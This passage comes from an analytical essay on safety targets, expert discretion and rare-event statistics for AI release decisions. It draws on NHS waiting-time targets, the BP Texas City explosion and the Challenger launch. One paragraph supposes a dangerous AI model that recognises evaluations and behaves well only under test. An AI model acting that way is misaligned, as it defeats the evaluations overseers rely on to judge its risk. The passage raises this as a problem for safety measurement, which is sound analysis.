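A release decision raises a different problem from motivating staff, because the person who knows most about the risk may not have the right to decide. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who knows little about a subordinate's proposal will usually approve it, because her own guess would probably be worse. The subordinate then has real authority without the formal right. Giving him the formal right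 as well encourages him to investigate, since nobody can overrule him, but he may use it to choose what suits him rather than the organization.

OpenAI's testers had little influence on the GPT-4o launch partly because the company's leaders had other evidence to rely on. An advisory group probably has more real authority when leaders have no numbers of their own.

When experts advise and leaders decide, information is lost if the two sides want different things. If leaders know that a safety team is more cautious than they are, they will discount its warnings, and the team will have a reason to exaggerate. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a boss does better by delegating to a better-informed subordinate than by asking for advice, as long as their conflict of interest isn't too large relative to the boss's uncertainty. Foerster and Habermacher describe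 this as a choice between losing information and losing control. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the boss worse off unless the conflict is extreme. That finding concerns a boss's veto over the expert, so it isn't an argument against letting a safety officer stop a launch.

A simple calculation in the same spirit compares an expert with a rule that depends on a test score. It uses four quantities, all on an arbitrary scale of risk:

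- **σ²** is the variance of the true risk, or how widely it differs from model to model around what the company expects.
- **τ²** is the variance of the measurement error in the test.
- **b** is the expert's bias, the amount by which she consistently over- or underestimates the risk.
- **v** is the variance of her remaining, random error.

The loss is the squared difference between the estimated risk and the true risk. A good rule doesn't take the score at face value. It starts from the expected risk and moves towards the score by the fraction σ²/(σ² + τ²), which is smaller when the test is noisier. Its average loss is σ²τ²/(σ² + τ²), and the expert's is b² + v. Judgment therefore wins when

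b² + v < σ²τ²/(σ² + τ²)

The following illustrative numbers are based on σ² = 4 and b = 0.7, so bias adds 0.49 to the expert's loss in every row.

| Measurement error τ² | Expert's random error v | Loss under the rule | Loss under judgment | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.99 | Rule |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.99 | Judgment |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.49 | Rule |

The first two rows show the usual argument for discretion. If the test gets worse and the expert doesn't, the company should trust the expert, and with these numbers the choice changes at a τ² of about 1.3. But the expert may well get worse too, because she often reads the same transcripts and relies on the same evaluations. If testers fail to draw out what a model can do, both the score and her impression will be too low. In the third row her random error has risen to 2, and the rule is again the better choice.

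An expert who knows only the test score can match the best rule based on that score but not beat it, and any bias makes her do worse. Poor measurement therefore favours discretion only if the expert has information that the test misses, as the GPT-4o testers did.

Even if the test is worthless, the company can ignore it and treat every model as having the expected risk, which limits the rule's average loss to σ², or 4 in the example. An expert whose loss exceeds 4 does worse than a rule that uses no information about the individual model. Economists have studied how well aid workers, civil servants and hiring managers use discretion, but nobody has a comparable record for judgments about AI catastrophes. Commercial pressure may also increase the expert's bias when a launch is close.

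The company can also combine expert judgment with the rule. In the second row, if their errors are independent, an average that gives the expert about two thirds of the weight has a loss of 0.66, lower than either alone. *Formal Measures in Informal Management* (Gibbons and Kaplan, 2015) describes a looser combination, in which managers use formal measures but decide how much weight to give each one after seeing circumstances that a contract couldn't specify. This resembles Google DeepMind's use of refusal rates as one piece of evidence among several. The looser approach works only if staff trust the managers to choose the weights in good faith, and combining helps less if the expert and the rule make the same mistakes.

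### Why rare harms are hard to target

Another reason the worst harms are difficult to measure is that a company will rarely or never see one. If a failure occurs with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. For large n, this chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so zero failures in n trials shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

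A model that gives no usable answer to 1,000 dangerous requests could still have a failure rate of 0.3%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one. Sending 30,000 short requests is easy, but checking the answers takes 2,500 hours if an expert has to spend five minutes on each. The trials must also be independent. If the 30,000 requests are minor variations on 100 questions, they may provide little more evidence than 100 trials, which would only show a rate below about 3%.

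When failures are rare, a target based on a limited number of trials does not reliably distinguish good work from bad. Suppose a team must get through 1,000 trials without a failure. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, the team will pass about 90% of the time. If the rate is ten times higher, it will still pass about 37% of the time.

For catastrophes, each release may count as only one trial. After 20 releases without a catastrophe, the chance of one at each release could still be as high as 14%. This small sample makes expert judgment as hard to evaluate as rules. An expert who approved all 20 releases has a perfect record, but she would probably have the same record if her judgment were poor.

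Companies therefore tend to measure something more common and hope it rises and falls with the rare harm, as oil companies did when they counted minor injuries. This solves the statistical problem but can bring back distortion, because the precautions that prevent common failures may differ from those that prevent catastrophes.

### What the models leave out

The comparison between a rule and an expert assumes that τ² stays the same whatever the company does with the test, but gaming can change it. If a company announces a limit and its staff start training the model on similar questions, τ² might rise from 1 to 4, and the rule that looked better beforehand would become the worse choice. Baker's model can represent gaming as a task that raises the score but has no value. If honest work and manipulation raise the score equally and take the same effort, the best bonus is half as large and the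 target captures half of the attainable gain.

One remedy is to keep people uncertain about what will count. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study a worker who knows which of two tasks is easier and is tempted to concentrate on it. If she doesn't know which task the employer will reward more, she has a reason to work on both, although she also bears more risk. A safety team could apply this by drawing test questions that the developers haven't seen. This is harder for a published threshold, because outsiders need to know the test to check the result.

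Baker's simple version also leaves out professional conscience, and the comparison with an expert counts it only as bias. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) argues that firms do best to hire managers who care more than the firm does about whatever is poorly measured. The firm can then strongly reward what it measures well and rely on the managers' preferences to prevent neglect of the rest. An AI company might likewise want safety staff who worry more about catastrophe than its leaders do.

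The direction of the bias matters too, because underestimating a catastrophic risk is usually much worse than overestimating it. Squared error weights the two equally, but suppose an underestimate counts ten times as much as an overestimate of the same size. With b = 0.7 and v = 0.5, the average loss is about 1.3 for an expert who leans towards caution and about 9.6 for one who leans equally far towards release. The company could also make its rule more cautious, so this doesn't favour judgment in general.

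Lopsided losses also change how pay should depend on performance. *Incentive Contracts and Downside Risk Sharing* (Sinclair-Desgagné and Spaeter, 2016) considers people who depend on someone else's work and especially fear bad outcomes, such as hospital patients and food safety regulators. It finds that pay should then rise more slowly as performance improves, so that a bad result lowers the worker's pay by more than an equally good result raises it. A large bonus for an exceptionally good safety score would do the opposite.

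Finally, these models treat measurement error as random. But if a dangerous AI model recognises evaluations and behaves well in each one, its risk score will be too low every time, and the error will be largest for the models that matter most. A company could then run 30,000 clean trials and learn only how the model behaves under test. An expert who talks to the model for three weeks has the same problem if it recognises her as a tester. She needs evidence that the model can't easily control, such as records of its behaviour in ordinary use when it has no sign of a test.

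## Hospital waiting-time targets in England

Economic models can show when a distorted target will help or do harm, but not how often each happens. The English National Health Service (NHS) offers unusually good evidence on this because, in the early 2000s, the government made hospital managers' jobs depend on meeting a few numerical targets, while neighbouring parts of the United Kingdom ran similar health services without doing so.

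### Targets and terror

Taxes pay for the NHS, and patients pay nothing when they use it, so people who need a non-urgent operation have to wait. In the early 1990s some waited more than two years. In 2000 the government announced that by the end of March 2001 no patient in England should wait more than 18 months for admission. The limit then fell in yearly steps to 15, 12 and nine months, and to six by the end of 2005. Ministers could give every hospital the same limit without working out its share of a national total. Other targets required that patients spend no more than four hours in emergency departments and that ambulances reach 75% of potentially life-threatening calls within eight minutes.

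From 2001 each hospital organisation, or trust, received a published rating of zero to three stars. The rating drew on about 50 measures, but a few key targets, mostly for waiting times, carried the greatest weight. Trusts with three stars gained more freedom from central control, while trusts with none faced public shaming. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that the health secretary called the first 12 zero-rated hospitals the "dirty dozen", and that six of their chief executives lost their jobs. At one zero-rated hospital, nurses asked for changing rooms because people were accosting them in the street when they were in uniform. Critics called the regime "targets and terror".

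### England compared with Scotland and Wales

Until 1999 the UK government set health policy for the whole country. It then handed the health service in Scotland and Wales to new administrations, neither of which adopted the English regime. Scotland kept a 12-month guarantee but didn't publish waits for individual hospitals or punish managers who missed it. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) notes that Wales and England had similar policies, hospital organisation and resources before 2001. Afterwards the main difference was what happened to hospitals that failed.

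This gives researchers a natural experiment, in which events outside their control create something like a treatment group and a control group. They can measure how waits changed in England, subtract the change in Scotland over the same years, and attribute the rest to the regime. The method works if waits in the two countries would have moved in parallel without the regime.

Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared England with Scotland using quarterly data from 1997 to 2004. Relative to Scotland, the share of English patients on the list who had waited more than six months fell by about 20%, the share over nine months by about 35%, and the share over 12 months by about 60%. They valued the reduction in waiting beyond six months at about £58 million a year, or 0.1% of the NHS budget, and thought the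 full benefit was probably larger.

Shortening queues could have harmed other patients, so *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) then looked at what else had changed.

| Outcome | Change in England relative to Scotland |
|---|---|
| Average wait for a non-emergency admission | 13 days shorter |
| Wait at the 90th percentile | 55 days shorter |
| Waits at the 10th and 25th percentiles | About 1 day longer |
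| Non-emergency admissions | 11% more |
| Emergency admissions | No clear change |
| Length of stay | No clear change |
| Deaths within 30 days, all admissions | 0.33 percentage points lower |
| Deaths within 30 days, heart attack patients aged 55 and over | 2.1 percentage points lower |

The hospitals under most pressure also responded most. Propper and colleagues measured pressure as the share of a hospital's waiting patients who would exceed the limit by the end of the quarter unless it treated them. Each additional percentage point in that share led to just under 1% more admissions. A hospital near the top of the pressure range admitted about 400 more patients a quarter than one near the bottom.

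These results are strong, but most of the estimated 13-day benefit comes from England avoiding an increase in waits. In the regression, after allowing for a trend the two countries shared, the average wait rose by about 12 days in Scotland and barely moved in England. The wait at the 90th percentile rose by 48 days in Scotland and fell by about seven in England. The estimate is therefore right only if English waits would also have lengthened without the targets. That is plausible, since waits also lengthened in Wales and Northern Ireland.

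The fall in deaths is less convincing evidence that the targets helped. If the targets had caused it, mortality should have fallen most in the hospitals under the most pressure, but Propper and colleagues found no such relation. It is safer to conclude that the targets did no harm large enough to show up in death rates.

Hospitals did some manipulation of their waiting lists. The limit applied only to patients on the active list, and hospitals could suspend patients who were unfit or unavailable for treatment, or remove them altogether. Each additional point of pressure led to about 2% more suspensions and 2.5% more removals. Some of this was probably overdue tidying of the lists, and the average quality of care didn't suffer measurably. But a patient wrongly removed from a hospital's list may never have had an operation there, and so wouldn't appear in statistics about treated patients.

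Scotland's gentler approach didn't ensure accurate figures either. Its published statistics left out several groups, including patients who had deferred treatment and those whom doctors considered a low priority. In December 2002 these groups made up 28% of everyone waiting. Scotland appeared to meet its 12-month guarantee, but Propper and colleagues found that it wouldn't have done so under English rules.

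They also caution that England introduced falling waiting-time limits, penalties for managers and close attention to individual hospitals at the same time, so they cannot tell from their study which of these mattered. The ambulance service provides some evidence, because the countries had the same target for it.

### Eight minutes

England and Wales both told their ambulance services to reach 75% of the most serious calls, known as category A, within eight minutes by 2001. In England, a trust that reached fewer than 65% in time could expect a zero-star rating. Only three English trusts met the 75% target in the year to March 2001. Four years later 26 of 31 did, according to Bevan and Hamblin. When the Welsh service failed, the government lowered the target to 65% and then to 60%, and the service missed those too. The target alone evidently did little, and fear for reputations and jobs seems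 to have driven England's improvement.

That fear also gave people a reason to change the records. An inspectorate, the Commission for Health Improvement, examined how many responses each trust had recorded at each length of time. Normally the number falls fairly smoothly as times get longer, but some trusts had recorded a cluster of responses just under eight minutes and few just over. To test whether chance could explain this, the inspectors fitted a line to the calls between seven and eight minutes and used it to predict how many should fall between eight and nine. In most trusts with a significant break at eight minutes, the recorded number was outside the predicted range.

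Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, report that about a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" times in this way. The inspectors estimated that corrections had raised a trust's reported performance by at most 6%, whereas reported performance had risen by up to 20%. Much of the improvement was therefore real. London's service, which improved from 40% to just over 75%, had reorganised its planning and management.

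Other ways of meeting the target left no spike. Trusts set their own definitions of category A, and the share of emergency calls they put in it ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Staff alleged that some services moved ambulances from the countryside into towns, where they could reach more people in eight minutes. Response times hardly improved for lower-priority calls, which had no eight-minute target.

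It is also unclear how many lives the faster responses saved. The government had justified the target by saying it could prevent as many as 1,800 deaths a year from heart attacks. Scottish data on cardiac arrests offered some support. Only 6% of patients survived to leave hospital, and researchers estimated that responding within five to eight minutes would raise this to 8–10%. But the star ratings were based on response times, with no measure of whether patients' hearts had started beating again. Staff often complained that a response taking 8.01 minutes counted as a failure even if they saved the patient.

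Bevan and Hood argue that when a hospital or ambulance service reports that it has met a target, the government cannot tell which of four things has happened. The service may be doing well all round, it may have neglected whatever is not measured, it may have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or it may have missed the target and altered the data. In the studies they cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed their figures. They feared that this share would grow as honest managers saw that honesty put them at a disadvantage.

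In the worst example cited, a hospital met its target for new eye appointments without falsifying data. It did so by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their sight over two years, and the true number was probably higher. This is the danger in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which rewarding one task draws effort away from another.

### The four-hour limit and deaths

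Emergency departments seemed likely to have the same problems. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours there, and by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. Bevan and Hood report that, to achieve this, some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the weeks when the government measured waiting times, and some kept patients outside in ambulances until they could be sure of treating them in time. Recorded times again clustered at the four-hour limit, though less sharply than in the ambulance data.

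The economists Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye used this clustering to test whether the limit had helped patients. Club Troppo's *When big brother knows best* (2018) reproduces their abstract. Their method, called bunching, assumes that without a limit the number of patients leaving would change smoothly with the time they had spent in the department. The researchers estimate that smooth curve from stays well away from four hours and compare it with the actual numbers. If the curve predicts that 300 patients would leave in the last ten minutes before the limit, but 700 do, the extra 400 would probably have stayed longer without the limit. The researchers use the size of the cluster and the gap after four hours to estimate how much time the limit saved. They can estimate its effect on treatment and survival with a similar comparison, provided they account for how the limit also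 changed which patients left when.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye found that the policy cut affected patients' waits by 19 minutes. It also distorted medical decisions. Doctors treated patients more intensively in the department and admitted more of them to hospital, which is expensive. Yet mortality fell by 14%. Either the shorter waits or the extra admissions could have explained the fall, so the researchers compared patients with conditions of different severity and hospitals with different levels of crowding. The results strongly suggested that the shorter waits had saved lives, and the researchers judged the gain to be worth its cost.

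The fall in mortality is the best evidence for targets in the English case, and perhaps in any of the cases from outside AI, because a hospital cannot easily falsify deaths. If staff had only recorded earlier departure times, as the ambulance services did with arrivals, mortality would have had no reason to fall. The result also counts against the usual argument for discretion. Doctors knew far more about each patient than ministers did and had been free to work faster before the limit existed, but a crude rule still improved on their decisions, probably because no individual doctor could fix the delays in the rest of the hospital that kept patients waiting.

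The estimated 14% fall in deaths applies only to patients whose stay the policy changed, not to all emergency patients. It also depends on the smooth curve accurately describing what would have happened without the limit. If the shorter waits saved lives, rather than the extra admissions, many of those admissions may have been a waste that a better-designed target could have avoided.

Patients' accounts are another reason for caution about the official figures. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96% of patients had left within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had. The 19-point gap is hard to explain by faulty memory alone.

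According to the review *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care*, the share of emergency patients hospitals had to deal with within the limit rose from 90% to 98% by 2005. A new government cut it to 95% in June 2010. In April 2011 the limit became one of several measures on a quality dashboard, making it somewhat less of a target and more of an indicator. The government had reduced the maximum wait for planned treatment to 18 weeks in 2008, according to OHE's *You Don’t Always Get What You Want*. Public ranking returned in September 2025, when the government began publishing league tables of NHS trusts.

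### Mid Staffordshire

While national figures were improving, patients at Stafford Hospital, which the Mid Staffordshire trust ran, were being badly neglected. Robert Francis, a barrister, led two inquiries into care there from 2005 to early 2009, and reported in 2010 and 2013. He found that staff had left patients lying in soiled sheets, put water out of their reach and failed to help those who couldn't feed themselves. In the emergency department, people without the necessary training decided which patients needed attention first.

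Francis held the trust's board mainly responsible because it had tolerated poor care and hadn't listened enough to patients and staff. He found that this was partly because the board had focused on national waiting-time targets, balancing its books and becoming a foundation trust, a status that brought more independence. In 2006–07 the trust cut staff to try to save £10 million, although its wards were already short of nurses. It became a foundation trust in February 2008, while the neglect continued.

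The four-hour limit contributed directly to this. Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the emergency department, told the inquiry that senior nurses had pressed staff to falsify waiting times so the department wouldn't breach the limit. Colleagues threatened her after she reported it. Other staff also raised concerns, with little result. Like OpenAI's testers before the GPT-4o launch, they could see a problem that the favourable numbers didn't show, but had no power to make anyone act on it.

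One set of numbers did point to the problem, so the failure can't be blamed on numbers in general. In 2007 published statistics showed that more patients were dying at the trust than its mix of cases would predict. Managers put this down largely to errors in how staff coded patients' conditions. They used their discretion to explain away a bad indicator that carried no automatic consequence, while focusing closely on targets that did. The statistics were less exact than newspapers later made them seem, and Francis warned against using them to calculate how many patients had died needlessly.

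Mid Staffordshire is therefore debatable as evidence against targets. Every hospital in England had the same waiting-time limits, and most did not fail in this way. The earlier reliance on professionals did not prevent disasters either. In the 1990s, the Bristol Royal Infirmary had very high mortality among children undergoing heart surgery. An official inquiry found no bad people or wilful harm, and nobody there had tried to hide the figures. Bevan and Hamblin argue that such scandals lasted as long as they did because the system was run on the assumption that everyone was already doing their best.

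The studies of average effects don't settle the matter either, because Propper and colleagues used data that ended no later than 2006 and measured quality mainly by deaths. A trust could leave hundreds of patients thirsty, frightened or in pain without changing those results. Bevan and Hood warned in 2006 that a three-star trust could contain a "scandalously poor clinical service".

### Why the results differed

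The targets did the most good where the measured wait was closely tied to harm. A patient who waits 15 months for a new hip spends those months in pain, so a shorter wait is itself a benefit. Waiting in emergency departments turned out to be dangerous as well as unpleasant. The target for new eye appointments was less closely tied to harm, because preventing blindness often depends on later appointments.

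It also mattered whether anyone could check the figures. Researchers could compare the official waiting lists with death records and with hospital discharge records, which the government didn't use to judge managers. But ambulance staff could enter the response times used to rate their own service. When the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, made spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002, it found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. Nobody audited the data systematically, and Bevan and Hood suspected that ministers preferred not to know. An isolated check didn't stop the gaming at Wiltshire's ambulance service. Inspectors had identified it as one of the worst offenders, but its control room was still altering times up to three years later. Bevan and Hood recommended independent audits, unannounced visits and some uncertainty about what inspectors would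 measure.

The third difference was what happened to work without a target. Propper and colleagues suggest that hospitals avoided neglecting such work partly because the government was spending more on the NHS and had announced the limits years in advance. A hospital with extra money can hire staff to shorten its queue. Mid Staffordshire had to meet the same limits while making cuts, and it saved money on nursing care, which the star ratings did not measure. Likewise, a target for one kind of safety work at an AI company is more dangerous when the company is also cutting safety staff or bringing a launch forward.

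About 1.7% of patients in the study died within 30 days of admission, and hospitals admit millions of people a year, so researchers could soon see whether a target was increasing or reducing deaths. AI companies cannot check targets for their gravest risks, such as biological attacks, in this way. The English experience is easier to apply to frequent problems, such as how quickly a company fixes jailbreaks reported by outsiders, who know when they sent the report and can test whether the fix works.

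## Injury rates and the BP Texas City explosion

An oil refinery may go decades without a major explosion, so its managers can't measure safety by counting explosions the way a hospital can count deaths. They need to track something more common, and BP's managers mostly tracked injuries. In July 2004, managers at BP's refinery in Texas City, near Houston, reported their lowest injury rate ever. Eight months later, an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180.

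### Personal safety and process safety

Personal safety concerns accidents that usually hurt one worker at a time, such as falls, cuts and vehicle collisions. Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases from the plant. The usual American measure of personal safety is the total recordable incident rate, the number of work injuries and illnesses that need more than first aid for every 200,000 hours worked. Since 100 full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, a rate of 1.0 means roughly one such case a year for every 100 full-time workers.

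The explosion shows why this rate is a poor measure of process safety. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), operators were restarting a unit after a month of maintenance and pumped flammable liquid into a 52-metre tower for over three hours without letting any out. The level gauge covered only the bottom of the tower and was badly calibrated. Shortly before the explosion, it showed the level at about 2.4 metres and falling, when it was actually 48 metres. A separate alarm also failed. The liquid overflowed into a disposal drum, shot out of its open stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The dead were all contractors working in or near temporary office trailers, some of which BP had placed within 40 metres of the drum.

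A company can lower its injury rate with handrails and seat belts without repairing a faulty gauge, and the rate includes a process failure only if someone gets hurt. BP's rate also counted a death the same as a cut that needed stitches. Liquid had risen above the gauge's range in more than three quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years. The same stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents, and BP investigated only two of them as safety incidents.

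The federal workplace safety regulator also relied on injury rates, concentrating its inspections on sites where they were high. This left less attention for refineries that might explode.

### A 25% cut, passed down

BP acquired Texas City when it merged with Amoco. In 1999 BP's chief executive told business units to cut their cash costs by at least 25% from 1998 levels by 2001, and the head of refining made clear to his managers that this was a directive. This was a crude form of cascading, because refineries got the same percentage regardless of their condition.

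One refinery manager thought the cut was unsafe after years of earlier savings and refused to make it in full. Texas City came close to the target within a year. It cut inspection and maintenance staff, training courses and fire drills, and its capital spending on safe operation and legal safety requirements fell by 45%. An internal analysis in 2002 attributed the refinery's poor condition to a decade of reduced maintenance and found that the cuts had been made without regard to its particular needs. In late 2004 BP's refining leaders still asked for another 25% cut for the following year. The head of the refinery objected and won back less than half of that amount.

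BP had some reason to think that Texas City was expensive. An industry comparison showed that the refinery spent more on maintenance than similar refineries, and its maintenance spending rose by 33% in 2003–04. But much of that increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns, which earlier maintenance might have prevented.

The cost target also had an advantage over safety, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict, because savings appeared in the same year's accounts while a postponed repair might do no visible damage for years. Consultants who surveyed the refinery in late 2004 found that people considered it more acceptable to save on equipment because the consequences might come "on someone else's watch". Texas City had had nine plant managers since 1997.

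### What the bonuses rewarded

BP's bonus plan at Texas City gave cost measures a weight of 50% and safety 10%. In 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure in the plan was the recordable injury rate. Managers' performance contracts also included deaths, days lost to injury and vehicle accidents, but no measures of process safety.

Bonuses for low injury rates are at most part of the explanation for the explosion. Costs counted for five times as much as safety in the bonus plan, and would have put pressure on maintenance even if the plan had left injuries out. The injury rate probably did more harm by reassuring people. A senior BP safety executive told investigators that the company's leaders had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved. The rate misled them even though they were using it as an indicator in that decision, with no reward attached.

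The bonus plan also provides suggestive evidence in favour of targets. The refinery tracked the share of process-safety tasks, such as fixing problems found in audits, that it completed on time. This share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the process-safety manager said it had fallen since the refinery dropped it from the bonus formula in 2003. The target seems to have worked as a **forcing function**, a commitment that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise postpone. Budget pressure could also explain part of the fall.

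### Warnings that changed little

BP's leaders did not lack information. The Chemical Safety Board lists a long series of internal warnings:

- **August 2002:** A study that BP shared with executives in London reported "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident" after more than 80 releases of flammable material in two years.
- **September 2003:** An audit called the condition of the refinery's equipment poor and criticised managers for tolerating overdue safety work.
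- **August 2004:** The process-safety manager reported that Texas City accounted for over 90% of BP's refining losses from process accidents that year.
- **January 2005:** The consultants, who had surveyed 1,080 employees, described an exceptional fear of catastrophe.
- **15 March 2005:** The refinery's own safety plan warned that the site would probably kill someone in the next 12 to 18 months.

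Two days after that last warning and six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance so far in 2005 might be the best ever.

BP responded mostly by trying to change workers' behaviour. After three people died in two accidents at the refinery in 2004, managers turned to stricter discipline and a programme in which staff reported 48,000 observations of how colleagues worked. These observations rarely covered the condition of equipment or the decisions of managers. The process-safety staff could report bad figures to the people running the refinery, but they seem to have lacked the power to halt a unit, which an independent technical authority would have.

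More expert discretion might have helped, but Texas City already had a good rule requiring senior staff to complete a safety review before a start-up and confirm that everyone who wasn't needed had left the area. They skipped the review on 23 March. If they had done it, many of the people in the trailers would probably have survived, even with the faulty gauge.

At the Chemical Safety Board's urging, BP commissioned an independent review of all five of its American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker panel after its chairman, former secretary of state James Baker, found serious process-safety problems at every refinery. According to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*, the panel's central theme was that BP had greatly improved personal safety and mistaken this for evidence about process safety. The panel also warned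 that a long period without an accident can make people complacent. By the 3/n rule, even 30 years without an explosion is compatible with a risk of nearly 10% a year.

### How much of an injury rate is chance

In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) question whether injury rates like BP's measure even personal safety well. They treated each hour of work as a trial with a tiny chance of injury and calculated how much the rate would vary if safety stayed the same.

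Suppose a company records five injuries in a million hours, a rate of 1.0 per 200,000 hours. The 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from 0.43 to 2.34. To narrow that interval to roughly 0.95 to 1.05, the company would need about 300 million hours, or 150,000 people working full-time for a year. Yet companies often report the rate to two decimal places and use it to choose contractors or judge managers.

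Smaller changes in an injury rate take more hours of work to detect. By the standard formula for comparing two rates, a company needs about 70 million hours before a change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1.0 to 0.8. BP had about 1,800 employees and 800 contractors at Texas City when the explosion happened, so the site would have needed nearly 14 years on each side of the change. It could have detected a halving of the rate with about two years on each side, so the measure can be useful at a large site that improves dramatically. But a bonus based on one year's rate depends partly on chance.

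Hallowell and colleagues then analysed monthly records from ten construction companies. They found that 96–98% of the variation in the injury rate was random, and that past rates predicted future ones reasonably well only with at least 100 months of data. They also found no association between the injury rate and deaths. This contradicts an old theory, popularised by the safety writer Herbert Heinrich, that minor and fatal accidents occur in a fixed ratio and have the same causes. If the theory were true, reducing small injuries would reliably reduce deaths.

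The findings from company records deserve more caution than the confidence intervals, which follow from the arithmetic of rare events and don't depend on those records. The study reports 3.26 trillion working hours over 15 years, which would require more than 100 million full-time workers at ten companies. That figure can't be right, though Hallowell and colleagues (2021) repeat it in the peer-reviewed version. If they meant billions, the companies would have had about 109,000 workers, which is plausible. Deaths are also so rare that a real but modest link with injuries could be hard to detect.

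### Counting leaks and overdue repairs

The Chemical Safety Board and the Baker panel both wanted BP to keep measuring safety and to measure process safety directly. They favoured a mixture of lagging indicators, which count things that have already gone wrong, and leading indicators, which track whether safeguards are in good order. In April 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, published RP 754, a standard for such indicators. It has four tiers, and some of what went wrong at Texas City would have fallen into the third and some into the fourth.

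| Tier | What it counts | Example | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences | A leak that causes a major fire | Public reporting |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A smaller leak that injures a worker | Public reporting |
| 3 | Events that put a safeguard to the test | Liquid rising above a tower's safe limit | Within the site |
| 4 | How well the site maintains its safeguards | Overdue inspections of gauges and alarms | Within the site |

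Events in the lower tiers are more frequent, so changes in their rate are easier to detect. Annual recorded leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, according to figures that the Chemical Safety Board took from the Baker panel. If leaks occur independently, chance would rarely make two such counts differ by more than about 60. BP therefore had one measure that was clearly worsening, while the injury rate it rewarded was too noisy to show much. The nearest equivalents at an AI company might be dangerous requests that pass one safeguard before another stops them, or safety tests that staff have postponed.

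Whether such indicators predict disasters is much less clear. Investigators looked closely at Texas City because it had exploded, and a fair test would also need refineries where leaks increased without an explosion. Even then, if a company acts on a warning and prevents an accident, the warning will look like a false alarm. Tier 1 events are also so rare at a single refinery that their yearly count has the same weakness as the injury rate.

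There is also no good evidence on how many major accidents the standard has prevented. It didn't prevent a fire that killed two workers at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio, in 2022. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025), published for the twentieth anniversary of Texas City, notes that the board's report on the Toledo fire referred to the earlier disaster. The fire shows that having the indicators is not enough to prevent a major accident, though one accident doesn't show that they failed.

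People can also game process-safety indicators. Texas City's maintenance system let staff close a job before they had done the work, and during the fatal start-up they ticked off critical steps that they hadn't completed. The true completion rate for safety tasks may therefore be much lower than the recorded one. A site can also improve its leak figures by reporting fewer leaks. The refinery's 2005 safety plan warned that people were not reporting all incidents because they feared the consequences. Rewarding low leak counts could therefore make the counts less reliable. Rewarding completed repairs is safer than rewarding low leak counts, provided that someone independent inspects the equipment.

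The Deepwater Horizon disaster suggests that the industry had only partly learned the lesson. On 20 April 2010, a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and destroyed the rig, killing 11 people. Managers from BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, were visiting that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. Earlier that day, the crew had explained away abnormal pressure test results that should have warned them the well wasn't sealed. The new standard appeared the same month, but it covered refineries and petrochemical plants, not drilling rigs. The following year, Transocean told its shareholders that 2010 had been its best year ever for safety, judging mainly by its recordable injury rate, and paid its executives safety bonuses. After a public outcry, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

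## NASA's shuttle losses and the US Navy's submarine safety programme

BP's managers relied on a number that measured the wrong kind of safety. In January 1986, engineers who wanted NASA to postpone the launch of the space shuttle Challenger lost the argument partly because they had hardly any numbers to support their case. NASA reorganised after losing Challenger, but in 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in a very similar way. The Columbia investigators recommended that NASA learn from the US Navy, which had tightened its submarine safety rules after a disaster of its own.

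### The night before Challenger

Two solid rocket boosters helped lift the shuttle. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments against burning gas. Cold rubber is stiff and slow to fill a gap. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared sealing a joint with a cold O-ring to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time on 28 January. The seals had been at 53°F (12°C) on the coldest previous flight, a year earlier, and gas had blown past two of them, leaving black soot. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) reconstructed the teleconference in which Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53°F.

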